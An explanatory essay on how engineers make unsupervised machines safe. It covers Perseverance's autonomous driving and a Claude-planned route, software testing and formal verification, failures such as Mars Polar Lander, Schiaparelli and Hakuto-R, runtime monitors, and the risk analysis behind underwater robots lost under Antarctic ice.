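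NASA (2026) announced in October that Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. The rover had covered 45.22 kilometres by 11 October. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that it used AutoNav for more than 90 per cent of that distance, compared with about 5 per cent for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

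Verma and colleagues' figure of 90 per cent includes drives in which the software mapped the terrain but ignored the map. These drives made up about 15 per cent of the distance at the time. Maimone and colleagues found that, up to December 2025, Perseverance had driven 75 per cent of its distance in the mode that steers around hazards. It drove another 23 per cent by following a path sent from Earth, without using its own map to judge whether the way ahead was safe. Three-quarters is therefore a better estimate of how much the rover steers itself, which is still a very large increase from 5 per cent.

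AutoNav also works only on some terrain. In March 2024 Perseverance entered ground that was too rocky and steep for the software's cautious settings, and several drives ended because AutoNav could find no safe path. For two months people planned the drives themselves, only as far as they could safely see. These drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres with AutoNav.

Engineers used those months to reconsider AutoNav's settings. They raised the steepest slope it would accept from 16 degrees to 20, and later to 24 after thousands of simulated drives, but left the automatic stop at 25 degrees. So the rover stopped when the terrain no longer suited the software, and people extended the operating domain after checking that it was safe, which was slow but left the rover unharmed.

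Perseverance also gradually loses track of its position as it drives. Small errors in visual odometry can add up to as much as 35 metres on a long drive. As the uncertainty grows, AutoNav enlarges the hazards on its map, until eventually every path looks too dangerous and the drive ends. Since February 2026, the rover has been able to correct its position estimate without help. It photographs its surroundings, compares them with a map made from orbit, and finds its location to within about 25 centimetres in roughly two minutes. In tests with data from 264 earlier stops, the method found the correct location every time.

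The calculation runs on a commercial processor that the rover previously used to work with the Ingenuity helicopter, and radiation has damaged some of its memory. The software therefore repeats the calculation, and one of the main computers accepts the position only if the results agree. On 2 February the first attempt failed a memory check, and the next two agreed. The method works only where engineers have already sent the rover a map, and the map for the February runs covered roughly a square kilometre. JPL therefore overstates the method's reach when it describes the distance the rover can now drive without contacting Earth as potentially unlimited.

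Rovers also choose some of what they study. Software called AEGIS finds rocks in camera images, ranks them by qualities scientists specified, and points an instrument at the best one. This is useful just after a drive, when the rover has reached a place that nobody on Earth has seen up close.

Onboard scheduling has also returned. Since about October 2023, a program called Simple Planner has run during all of Perseverance's driving, arm and sampling work. It can adjust the schedule when an activity finishes early or late, which saves energy and leaves more time for driving and sampling. Simple Planner does part of what Remote Agent's planner did in 1999, but people still choose the rover's activities.

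### A route written by a language model

The Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints chosen by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world.

Human planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart. For these drives, engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and assembled a continuous route from ten-metre segments. It critiqued and revised its draft, then wrote the commands in the rover's programming language, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

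All of this happened on Earth, before the rover moved. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the kind of readings the real rover would send back. They sent the plan to Mars only after these checks. AutoNav then steered the rover between the waypoints as usual.

JPL says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic gives a slightly different account, in which engineers reviewed the route and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, they divided the route more precisely than Claude had, because ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples on either side.

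The drives are good evidence that a general-purpose model can draft a rover's route well enough for experts to approve it with small corrections. According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that this will halve planning time, which would help a team that has lost many people to layoffs, budget cuts and other jobs. But people can already plan routes in the time available, so the saving is in cost. The model made no decisions on Mars, and Perseverance had no more onboard autonomy during these drives than the week before. Other teams have separately run language models on computers in orbit.

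Two successful drives also can't show how often such a model would make a serious mistake, or what would happen if nobody reviewed its work. If Claude had sent the rover towards a boulder, AutoNav would probably have steered around it or stopped. Sand, the subject of the one correction Anthropic describes, is more dangerous because AutoNav doesn't detect it. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

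## Can checking software beforehand replace watching it?

When nobody can watch a machine act, its developers have to find its faults before they deploy it. This involves verification, checking that the software meets its specification (the document that sets out what it must do), and validation, checking that the specification suits the world in which the machine will work. A program can pass verification and still fail because its specification was wrong.

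The team behind Remote Agent, the program that ran the probe Deep Space 1 for two days in May 1999, came close to this kind of failure. Nayak and colleagues report that the program's planner had passed tests that assumed the craft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, when real turns could take over an hour. The team noticed the error before the flight.

Developers can test software or prove that it meets its specification. They can also add a runtime monitor, a simple program that checks the more complex software while it runs.

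### How much testing is enough?

Suppose a program runs n times without failing, under conditions that match real use. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which so lucky a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small clinical trials, gives the formula, which for 95 per cent confidence is

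p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n. For example, the 264 successful tests of JPL's method for locating the Perseverance rover can't rule out an error rate of about 1 in 90.

The rule also applies to hours of operation. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, report that the fault that stopped Remote Agent in space had not appeared in more than 300 hours of tests on JPL's flight testbed. Those tests could not rule out a fault that struck once every 100 hours. At that rate, the program would have had an 18 per cent chance of hitting the fault in its first 20 hours of flight, which is roughly how long it ran before failing. So the failure was bad luck, but the tests had not shown it to be very unlikely.

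Some industries need far lower rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Showing by tests that a system meets the requirement would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running side by side, it would still take 340 years.

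Fixing a fault weakens the evidence that a program is reliable, because the earlier successful trials tested the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, so developers have to run the new version for a long time before they can trust it as much as the old one. Remote Agent's team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of its most realistic testbeds. As the flight approached, a review board therefore became reluctant to allow any changes. It rejected 18 of 66 proposals, including six of the last ten. The board often chose to keep a known bug, which the team could avoid by restricting what the program did in flight, rather than accept a fix that nobody had time to test.

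### Butler and Finelli's argument

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could avoid the long testing needed to measure very low failure rates. Their example was a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they should expect to wait 114 years to see one failure.

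Measuring how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs, and extrapolating, does not make testing short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed five bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after they removed 23 bugs. But the bugs that remain longest rarely cause failures, and the 23rd would take more than 300,000 years to cause one.

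Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority result. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A likely reason, which Littlewood and Strigini mention, is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. Developers could measure how often versions fail together, but for very rare failures this needs as much testing as before.

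Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept weaker requirements or stop trying to establish such reliability by experiment, though the researchers liked neither option.

### Why do airliners not crash more often?

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, compares what tests can show with the actual accident record. Suppose tests can show only that each critical system on an airliner fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, the test results would be compatible with up to 500,000 fatal accidents a year. There were actually about 40 airliner accidents a year, from all causes, so aircraft software is clearly much better than tests could show. This is consistent with Butler and Finelli's argument, which is about what anyone can know before the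 software enters service.

Bishop thinks developers can justify stronger claims in advance, because a software failure doesn't always cause an accident and engineers can fix a fault once it has appeared. In his example, one dangerous fault remains in an aircraft system and each failure gives engineers a one in ten chance of fixing it, so the fleet should have about ten failures before the fault is fixed. If one failure in 1,000 causes an accident and airlines ground the fleet during each attempted repair, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's lifetime is 0.01. If they keep flying and each attempt takes three months, the figure rises to 0.021.

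This answer works much better for airliners than for machines that nobody supervises, though Bishop acknowledges that the earliest airline passengers might bear more of the risk. His figure of one in 1,000 depends partly on backup systems and partly on a pilot who can step in. He credits human intervention with reducing accidents about tenfold, so without it the expected number rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The argument also assumes a fleet, in which most machines benefit from faults found in a few, but a space agency may build only one lander.

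Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their earlier basic conclusion was still valid, but denied that the same numerical limit applies to every system. Faster computers had made far more simulated tests possible. As the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is accurate and whether the software that marks the results is correct.

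They also recommended treating careful development and proof as evidence that a program might have no faults. A perfect program has a failure rate of zero, so good grounds for believing a program is perfect could support a reliability claim that no feasible amount of testing could. This seems the most promising reply, but it needs evidence of how often such confidence is justified. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting even basic evidence of this kind, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

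### Finding a deadlock without waiting for it

Tests sample a program's behaviour, whereas formal methods use mathematics to cover every behaviour of the program, or of a simplified model of it. In model checking, one such method, an engineer writes a model with a finite number of states and a property that should always hold. A tool then tries every sequence of steps the model allows. If a sequence breaks the property, the tool prints that sequence so the engineer can see how the failure happens.

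In April and May 1997, two years before Remote Agent flew, Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center applied a model checker called SPIN to part of its executive, the component that issued commands. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took about 12 person-weeks. SPIN searched each version of the model in at most 20 seconds.

Tasks in the executive used locks to reserve parts of the spacecraft, so that one task could not turn on a camera while another was turning it off. The researchers used SPIN to check that every task released its locks before it ended, and that tasks were always notified when something they depended on had failed. They found five errors. Four arose when tasks interrupted each other at unexpected moments, and the fifth only wasted time. Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

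One of the four was a gap between checking for news and going to sleep. The same mistake, in a different part of the code, stopped Remote Agent in flight. It involved two processes that took turns to wake each other. Process A slept until it received event 1, then sent event 2. Process B slept until it received event 2, then sent event 1. To avoid missing anything while it was busy, A compared a counter of past events with the number it had last recorded, and went to sleep only if they matched. The deadlock could then happen like this:

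1. A has recorded five occurrences of event 1, and the counter also stands at five. A concludes that there is no news and is about to sleep.
2. Before it does, the computer switches to B. B sends event 1, and the counter rises to six. The event would wake A if A were asleep, but A isn't asleep yet.
3. B has nothing more to do, so it goes to sleep until A sends event 2.
4. The computer switches back to A, which continues from where it stopped. It has already checked the counter, so it goes to sleep until B sends event 1.

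Each process now waits for an event that only the other can send, so neither ever wakes. The solution is to put the check and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the computer may not interrupt. B can then send its event only before the check or after A has fallen asleep. In the first case, the check detects the new number and A stays awake. In the second, the event wakes A.

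The gap is so short that an interruption almost never falls inside it, which is why thousands of runs on the ground had missed the fault. A model checker tries an interruption at every point, so finding the fault doesn't depend on luck.

After the flight, the same researchers tried to find the fault without being told where it was. They received the code on a Friday. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the others modelled these without hints. On the Sunday, their tool reported the deadlock. The search was probably easier than it would normally be, because they recognised the pattern from 1997 and knew roughly which processes had been communicating.

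A proof covers only the code that somebody modelled, as it was at the time. The researchers didn't find the error before the flight because the programmers wrote the faulty part after the 1997 analysis had ended. The researchers had set out to evaluate the method and didn't have the resources to check the whole program. They had also simplified the code by judgement, without proving that the simpler model kept all the code's errors.

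### Three landers and three wrong assumptions

A space agency willing to accept a one in 100 chance that software will destroy its lander needs about 300 simulated landings without a failure. That is far easier than the three billion hours needed for an airliner, but the simulation must represent the planet and the craft realistically. Three landers were lost largely because their designers made wrong assumptions about what the software would encounter.

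Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in December 1999. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut off the engines. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the legs had probably triggered a brief false signal from the sensors as they unfolded high above the ground. The software stored this signal and shut off the engines when it later began to act on touchdown signals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*, the craft was then about 130 feet (40 metres) up and would have hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour. The review board found the evidence for this explanation compelling, but it had no flight data to confirm it and could not rule out other causes, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

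The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars in October 2016. The agency's inquiry found that the craft had swung under its parachute more violently than the simulations predicted. A sensor that measured its rotation stayed at its maximum reading for about a second, and the navigation software treated this reading as accurate. The software calculated that the craft had turned almost upside down, which led it to calculate that the craft was below the ground. Schiaparelli was still about 3.7 kilometres up when it released the parachute, fired the braking engines for a few seconds and switched on the equipment meant for use after landing.

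In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1. The company's analysis found that the measured altitude jumped when the craft flew over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. The software rejected altimeter readings too far from its own estimate, in case the altimeter failed, and so it rejected the correct readings. The lander descended gently until its software estimated an altitude of zero, when it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It stayed there until it ran out of fuel and fell. ispace had changed the landing site after a major design review, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new approach.

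A proof that the software met its specification would probably not have saved any of them. Hakuto-R's filter rejected every reading too far from the estimate, as specified, and an engineer could have proved beforehand that it would. Proving that the craft would land safely requires a description of the Moon, including how suddenly the height of the ground can change, so the proof would have included the mistaken assumption that led to the crash. A proof for Schiaparelli would likewise have included the mistaken assumption about how it would swing under its parachute.

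Mars Polar Lander comes closest to being an exception. A model checker could easily have found the stored signal if its model had let the sensors fire when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this could happen, but the software requirements didn't describe it, so anyone who built a model from them would probably have left it out.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the description may not match reality. Bishop adds that simulated tests have the same weakness, because developers who base them on a mistaken requirement leave out the same features of the world that the requirement does. More simulated landings would not have helped ispace if none of them included the cliff.

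### Runtime monitors

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex, a design for using complex software that nobody can fully check. The complex program normally controls the machine, but a monitor switches control to a much simpler program when the machine's condition nears a set limit. Developers need to check only the monitor and the simple program thoroughly, and they can replace the complex one at any time.

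A cart, for example, drives towards a wall at its top speed of 4 metres a second. Its simple controller can only brake, which reduces the speed by 2 metres a second every second, so the cart needs 4 metres to stop. The monitor measures the distance to the wall every half-second, during which the cart covers 2 metres. The measurement may be up to half a metre too high. The monitor must therefore switch to the brakes at any reading of 6.5 metres or less. If it reads 7 metres, the complex program can continue. At the next check the reading is about 5 metres, so the monitor switches to the brakes and the cart stops at least half a metre from the wall.

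If the designers had set the limit at 3 metres, the monitor would detect the danger correctly, but the cart would still hit the wall at about 2 metres a second. Simplex works only if the safe controller can still recover when it takes over, allowing for every delay and error. The calculation also assumes a dry floor. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the cart needs 8 metres to stop, and switching at 5 metres is too late.

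Perseverance's automatic stop at 25 degrees of tilt works much like this, so engineers could let the driving software attempt steeper slopes without changing the stop. A rover can nearly always recover by stopping, but a lander under rocket power would need a safe controller that could land it, and building that controller is most of the original problem.

A monitor also needs reliable information. One that used Schiaparelli's rotation sensor could have arrived at the same false altitude. A rule that no craft can be below the ground might have helped, since it would at least have shown that something was wrong. But Hakuto-R's filter was also a check for implausible readings, and it discarded correct ones. Designers still have to know enough about the environment to decide which readings are implausible.

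### Learned components and language models

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, but they train learned components, such as neural networks, on examples, often because they can't write the instructions. Nobody has a complete definition of how a boulder looks in every possible photograph, so an engineer can't prove that a network recognises all boulders. For some networks, mathematicians can prove narrower properties, such as that slightly brightening a particular picture will not change the answer. These proofs are useful, but they don't show that the answer was right.

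Learned components can be tested like other software, with the same arithmetic and the same need for realistic conditions. Aviation regulators have concentrated on those conditions. In guidance published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked developers to define a learned component's operating domain and show that their data covers it. The guidance applies to systems that assist or work with people, and EASA left more autonomous ones for later. EASA began consulting on its first formal proposal for AI in November 2025.

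A US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap, also from 2024, separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use. The distinction matters because earlier tests are weaker evidence about how a system will behave once it has changed, whether through learning or a bug fix.

Language models are harder to check than a network that looks for boulders, because they accept almost any text and can produce almost any text in reply. No set of tests can represent everything users might ask for, and developers often replace the models. A language model chose the waypoints for two Mars drives in December 2025. Both drives succeeded, but with only two trials, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78 per cent on the failure rate.

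JPL's engineers checked the particular commands on a virtual rover before sending them, so they didn't need to know how reliable the model was in general. Checking one plan is much easier than checking the system that produced it, because the engineers have to consider only what that plan would do. A runtime monitor could make some of these checks without people if developers had a good simulator and could state what made a plan unacceptable. For a rover, they can set limits on slope, tilt and distance. For an agent that sends messages and writes its own programs, they can forbid particular actions, such as payments above a certain amount, and a monitor can enforce those rules reliably. But no current method can show that everything such an agent might do within those limits is safe.

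## What happens to robots under ice and in the deep ocean?

A robot under an Antarctic ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet, may be out of contact for over 24 hours even when it is less than 20 kilometres from open water. By comparison, engineers can send a Mars rover new instructions almost every day. Researchers send robots under the ice because satellites can't show how the sea melts it from below, and this melting affects how fast sea levels will rise.

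### Communicating by sound

Seawater absorbs radio waves, so a submerged robot can use neither ordinary radio nor satellite positioning. Sound carries much further, but at about 1,500 metres a second it takes about 13 seconds to travel 10 kilometres and back. Over such distances, acoustic modems usually carry no more than a few thousand bits a second, which is far too slow for live video.

Range is often a bigger problem than delay. Ran was a 7.5-metre autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), a robot that swims without a cable, and belonged to the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It could exchange acoustic signals with its ship over only 2 to 3 kilometres, according to the specifications in the university's *Ran*. Under the ice it went far beyond that range and was out of contact for hours, so nobody could supervise it live.

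An AUV also has to work out its own position. Ran measured its speed with sound pulses and its turns with motion sensors, then added up its movements. The error was less than 0.08 per cent of the distance travelled, or about 27 metres on a trip of 17 kilometres in and 17 back. On the longest dive its batteries allowed, 300 kilometres, the error could reach 240 metres.

That accuracy depends on correct settings. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) lists a mistake in which someone configured an upward-looking sensor on the British vehicle Autosub3 as a downward-looking one. The vehicle used the sea surface as its reference instead of the seabed, and its navigation was out by a factor of 1.5. In open water an AUV can surface and get a satellite fix, but under an ice shelf it would keep using the wrong position and might never find its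 way out.

### From programming to rendezvous

In 2022 Ran surveyed the underside of the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica. Over 27 days it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres and reached 17 kilometres into the water-filled cavity under the ice, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a joint US and British research programme. Britain's National Oceanography Centre (2024) describes this as one 1,000-kilometre mission, but Ran could stay down for only 36 hours at a time, so it must have made a series of dives.

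The researchers programmed each route in advance without a map of the cavity. They began with dives outside the ice and close to the seabed, where there was little to hit. They used what they learned to plan more difficult routes, and eventually sent Ran to scan the ice from about 50 metres below. People could therefore supervise the survey between dives, but not during them.

At its cruising speed of 4 knots, Ran covered 50 metres in about 25 seconds. It had to deal with obstacles itself. An AUV that detects an obstacle can change depth, steer around it, or go back the way it came. Going back is probably the safest choice in an unknown cavity, because the vehicle has already found that path clear, but it needs to know its position accurately to retrace the path.

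Designers also have to decide when the vehicle should abandon its mission. Autosub3's software, for example, aborted if part of the vehicle's internal network stopped responding or if the vehicle went too deep. In open water, a vehicle in trouble has fallback states. Griffiths and Trembanis explain that it can rise to the surface or sink to the seabed, and can send its position from either place.

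A vehicle under an ice shelf cannot surface and call its operators. The ice is typically 180 metres thick even at its seaward edge, so a vehicle that floats upwards gets stuck against the underside of the ice. Griffiths and Trembanis put the chance of recovering it at almost zero. A robot on a cable might reach it if it is within a few hundred metres of the edge. Further in, a team could drill through the ice with hot water, at great expense, if it knew exactly where to drill.

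The nearest safe place to wait is therefore open water, and the vehicle has to get there by itself. Ran needed more than two hours to reach it from the far end of its route under Dotson. A vehicle under ice that can still move and steer may do better to keep going despite faults that would justify an immediate stop elsewhere. Space engineers make a similar choice when they program a probe to continue an engine burn despite a fault.

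If everything works, the vehicle leaves the cavity and meets its ship at a programmed rendezvous point. The team cannot find out what happened until then.

Autosub3 had a luckier accident in the Celtic Sea, where there is no ice. A faulty navigation sensor sent it in the wrong direction, and it hit the seabed and became entangled in a discarded fishing net, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3*. Searchers estimated its position from its emergency beacon but were short of time and left it there. Another ship collected it a few weeks later, and engineers had it working again within two months.

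### Autosub2

Autosub3's predecessor, Autosub2, disappeared on 16 February 2005 under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica, about 15 kilometres from the edge and beneath 250 metres of ice. Griffiths and Trembanis reported two years later that only two AUVs had attempted missions under an ice shelf, and their operators had lost both. Autosub2 disappeared on its second such mission and the other vehicle on its first.

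The official *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) blamed a technical failure but could not identify it, because nobody could recover the vehicle. The inquiry judged it equally likely that Autosub2 had lost power or had received an abort command. If it received an abort command, a safeguard meant to save the vehicle may have trapped it under the ice.

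The inquiry also estimated a 52 per cent chance that the original fault came from manufacturing or assembly, 25 per cent from maintenance and 14 per cent from design, with operations and outside causes much less likely. These figures are judgements about a wreck that nobody has examined, so their precision is misleading. But Strutt gave good reasons to worry about assembly. The vehicle had many electrical connections and places where water could leak in, and more intelligent software would not have fixed a bad connector.

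### ABE and Nereus

The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States lost two robots in deep water, where nothing blocked their way to the surface. The first was ABE, a 15-year-old AUV. On 5 March 2010, it had just reached the seafloor off Chile, at a depth of about 3,000 metres, to begin its 222nd research dive. It released its descent weights and levelled off, and then both of its acoustic transponders went silent.

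ABE had several independent systems for returning to the surface. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Pioneering Deep-Sea Robot Lost at Sea* (2010) reports that the team suspected that one of the glass spheres that kept the vehicle buoyant had imploded. At that depth, one implosion would have made the other spheres implode too, and destroyed the vehicle's communication and return equipment. If that is right, one failed sphere disabled all of the return systems, even though they were independent of each other.

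The second vehicle, Nereus, could work as an AUV, but on this expedition pilots steered it live through an optical-fibre tether. On 10 May 2014, local time, it was 9,990 metres down in the Kermadec Trench near New Zealand, moving towards a piece of equipment on the seafloor, when all five camera feeds went black.

At first this did not seem serious, because the pilots lost the pictures at the end of every dive, usually by cutting the fibre on purpose. They would then send an acoustic command to drop the weights that held the vehicle down, but this time Nereus did not respond. According to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *FAQ* (2014), a timer should still have released weights after 30 minutes and again after six hours, so the crew posted lookouts.

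They saw debris instead, nearly 13 hours after losing contact. A team member then recalled hearing two loud sounds below decks around when the screens went dark, followed by a noise like popcorn, according to slides published by UNOLS, an association of American institutions that use research ships. *R.I.P. Nereus* (Pratt, 2014) reports that the debris pointed to an implosion, probably of one or more ceramic buoyancy spheres.

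The pilots had pictures, a working link and full control until the vehicle failed, but an implosion happens in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone at the controls to prevent. Better supervision might have saved Autosub2, if it aborted when it could have continued, but probably not ABE or Nereus, which needed stronger parts.

### Ran

Ran returned to Antarctica in January 2024 aboard the South Korean icebreaker Araon. The team planned to repeat the Dotson survey to see what had changed, but Ran completed only one dive there before it disappeared.

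Reports of the loss disagree about where and when it happened. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* discusses only Thwaites Glacier, where Ran had also dived that month. But an account from the project's leader, the oceanographer Anna Wåhlin, should settle the location. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration quotes her as saying that Ran is very likely still under the Dotson Ice Shelf, the target of its last mission.

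Ran most likely disappeared on 27 or 28 January, although the Collaboration dates the loss to the first weekend of February. The university has since dated it to January. Its announcement, which the news site Phys.org carried in January as *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024), says that Ran disappeared "this weekend". On Sunday 4 February, The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf* (2024) said "last weekend".

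Ran failed to appear at its rendezvous point after a long journey under the ice. Araon interrupted its voyage home, and the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing. Wåhlin compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack without knowing where the haystack was. She suspected that Ran had got into trouble and that something had then prevented it from getting out, but the cause is unknown because the data from the dive were lost with the vehicle.

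Wåhlin said that experience from over 40 missions under ice had given the team confidence. This was reasonable, but at 95 per cent confidence, 40 successes in a row are compatible with a risk of failure of up to 7 per cent per mission. That limit holds only if the missions were equally difficult, and the team deliberately made them harder as it went along.

The University of Gothenburg is buying a replacement, Ran II, with a donation and the insurance money. The university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* gives a delivery date of winter 2026/27. Ran II will have better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies. Both improvements seem sensible, but no one can say whether either would have saved Ran, because the cause of its loss is unknown.

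### How do operators price the risk?

Owners of these vehicles expect to lose some of them. If each mission carries an independent 5 per cent risk of loss, a vehicle has about a 49 per cent chance of surviving 14 missions (0.95^14) and about a 13 per cent chance of surviving 40.

After the loss of Autosub2, the National Oceanography Centre developed a formal process for deciding which missions to allow. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes the main steps. The vehicle's owner sets the highest acceptable probability of losing it, based on what it costs to buy, run and replace. The lead scientist lists the missions, with the distance each covers under sea ice or an ice shelf. Engineers then estimate the probability of loss. If it exceeds the owner's limit, the team has to reduce the risk or give up some of the missions.

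The engineers' estimate of the risk is the hard part, because too few vehicles have gone under ice shelves to calculate a loss rate from past missions. But there were many records of faults in safer water, so Griffiths and Trembanis proposed asking experts how likely each fault would be to cause a loss somewhere more dangerous.

One example is a software bug that struck an earlier vehicle, Autosub1, in the North Sea in 1999. Seven hours after launch, the vehicle began circling in a small oval at the correct depth and did not stop. The ship's crew found it easily by listening for its acoustic signal. One expert put the probability of losing the vehicle to this bug at 0.001 in open water, 0.003 near the coast, 0.1 under sea ice and 0.7 under an ice shelf. The last figure was below 1 only because some missions would end before the bug appeared.

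Eight outside experts estimated how likely each of 63 faults in Autosub3 was to lead to the loss of the vehicle (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010, *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*). The average probability per fault was about 2 per cent in open water and 26 per cent under an ice shelf. Individual experts' averages for ice shelves ranged from 7 to 39 per cent, so Brito and Griffiths built separate optimistic and pessimistic models instead of using a single average.

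Even the optimistic model treated some faults as very dangerous:

| Fault recorded in open water | Probability of loss under an ice shelf (optimistic model) |
|---|---|
| A recovery line came out and jammed the motor | 0.98 |
| A flooded actuator left a control surface stuck | 0.89 |
| A network failure triggered an abort | 0.73 |
| The vehicle headed off in an uncontrolled direction | 0.65 |

The recovery line was meant to help a crew lift the vehicle out of the water, and the abort to protect it. Two of the four worst faults therefore involved equipment or software that makes an AUV safer in open water.

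Brito and colleagues then turned these judgements into a survival curve, which shows the probability that the vehicle is still intact after a given distance. They adapted the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. In a simplified example, 20 missions travel at least 30 kilometres and one of them develops a fault at that point. If the experts give that fault a 0.5 probability of causing a loss, the curve falls there by 0.5/20, or 2.5 per cent of its current value. Repeating this for every fault gives the whole curve.

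The team also used the curve to decide how far the vehicle should travel under observation before going under the ice. Suppose the probability of survival is 0.90 after 10 kilometres, 0.82 after 50 and 0.81 after 60. A vehicle that goes straight under the ice for 50 kilometres has an 18 per cent risk of loss. If it first completes 10 kilometres near the ship, its chance of surviving the next 50 is 0.81/0.90, so the risk falls to 10 per cent. Any early fault appears where the crew can deal with it. A 10-kilometre trial would not have caught the Autosub1 bug, which appeared after 34 kilometres.

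Autosub3 went under the ice shelf of Pine Island Glacier in early 2009. It completed three missions, covering about 180 kilometres under the ice. On the fourth, it had a serious collision 55 kilometres in but came back. The team updated its risk estimate for the two remaining missions, and the owner decided that the risk was still acceptable. Autosub3 survived both and covered 510 kilometres under the shelf in all.

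This success suggests that the experts' figures were too pessimistic to use unchanged. In its earlier trials Autosub3 had developed a fault about every 32 kilometres, which would mean about 16 faults over 510 kilometres. If each carried a 26 per cent chance of loss, the vehicle would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving. This check is crude because the engineers had presumably fixed many of the faults and some of the trials had been deliberately severe. The campaign may also have been lucky. But the check shows how much the estimated risk depends on which old faults the engineers expect to recur.

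*Fuzzy System Dynamics Risk Analysis (FuSDRA) of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations* criticises existing methods for concentrating on the vehicle and neglecting organisational and human influences. This seems fair, since the Autosub2 inquiry thought that the most likely sources of the fault were assembly and maintenance, which people carry out. Expert surveys are also slow, so Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for predicting risk of autonomous underwater vehicle loss*, looked for a way to apply existing judgements more widely.

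The method's great advantage is that someone must state an acceptable risk before the vehicle leaves. They can state it in purely financial terms because the owner bears most of the loss. Ran cost 38 million Swedish kronor, about $3 million, and nobody was on board.

### A tether as thin as a hair

Engineers can also restore the communications link. Crews have long controlled robots from ships through armoured steel cables, but these work badly in pack ice because the ship has to drift with the ice and drags the cable along. According to Woods Hole slides that UNOLS published in June 2014, such a robot has a working area of only about 500 metres under the ship. Ice can also damage the cable, and an ordinary tethered robot cannot return without it.

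Woods Hole developed Nereid Under Ice, a vehicle that trails a hair-thin optical fibre up to 20 kilometres long. The fibre carries live pictures to the pilot and commands back, so the pilot can inspect something unexpected immediately. This makes supervision under ice possible within the fibre's reach, though it is costly.

A 20-kilometre fibre would just have reached the farthest point of Ran's survey under Dotson in a straight line. It would have been too short for the full survey, because Ran travelled back and forth, and for Autosub3's trip to 55 kilometres. A fibre that thin can also snag and break. When Nereus lost its fibre by accident, as it sometimes did, it could normally drop its weights and float up. But a vehicle under ice has to find its own way out, so designers still need to make it able to return alone, even if it rarely has to.

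### A float with one rule

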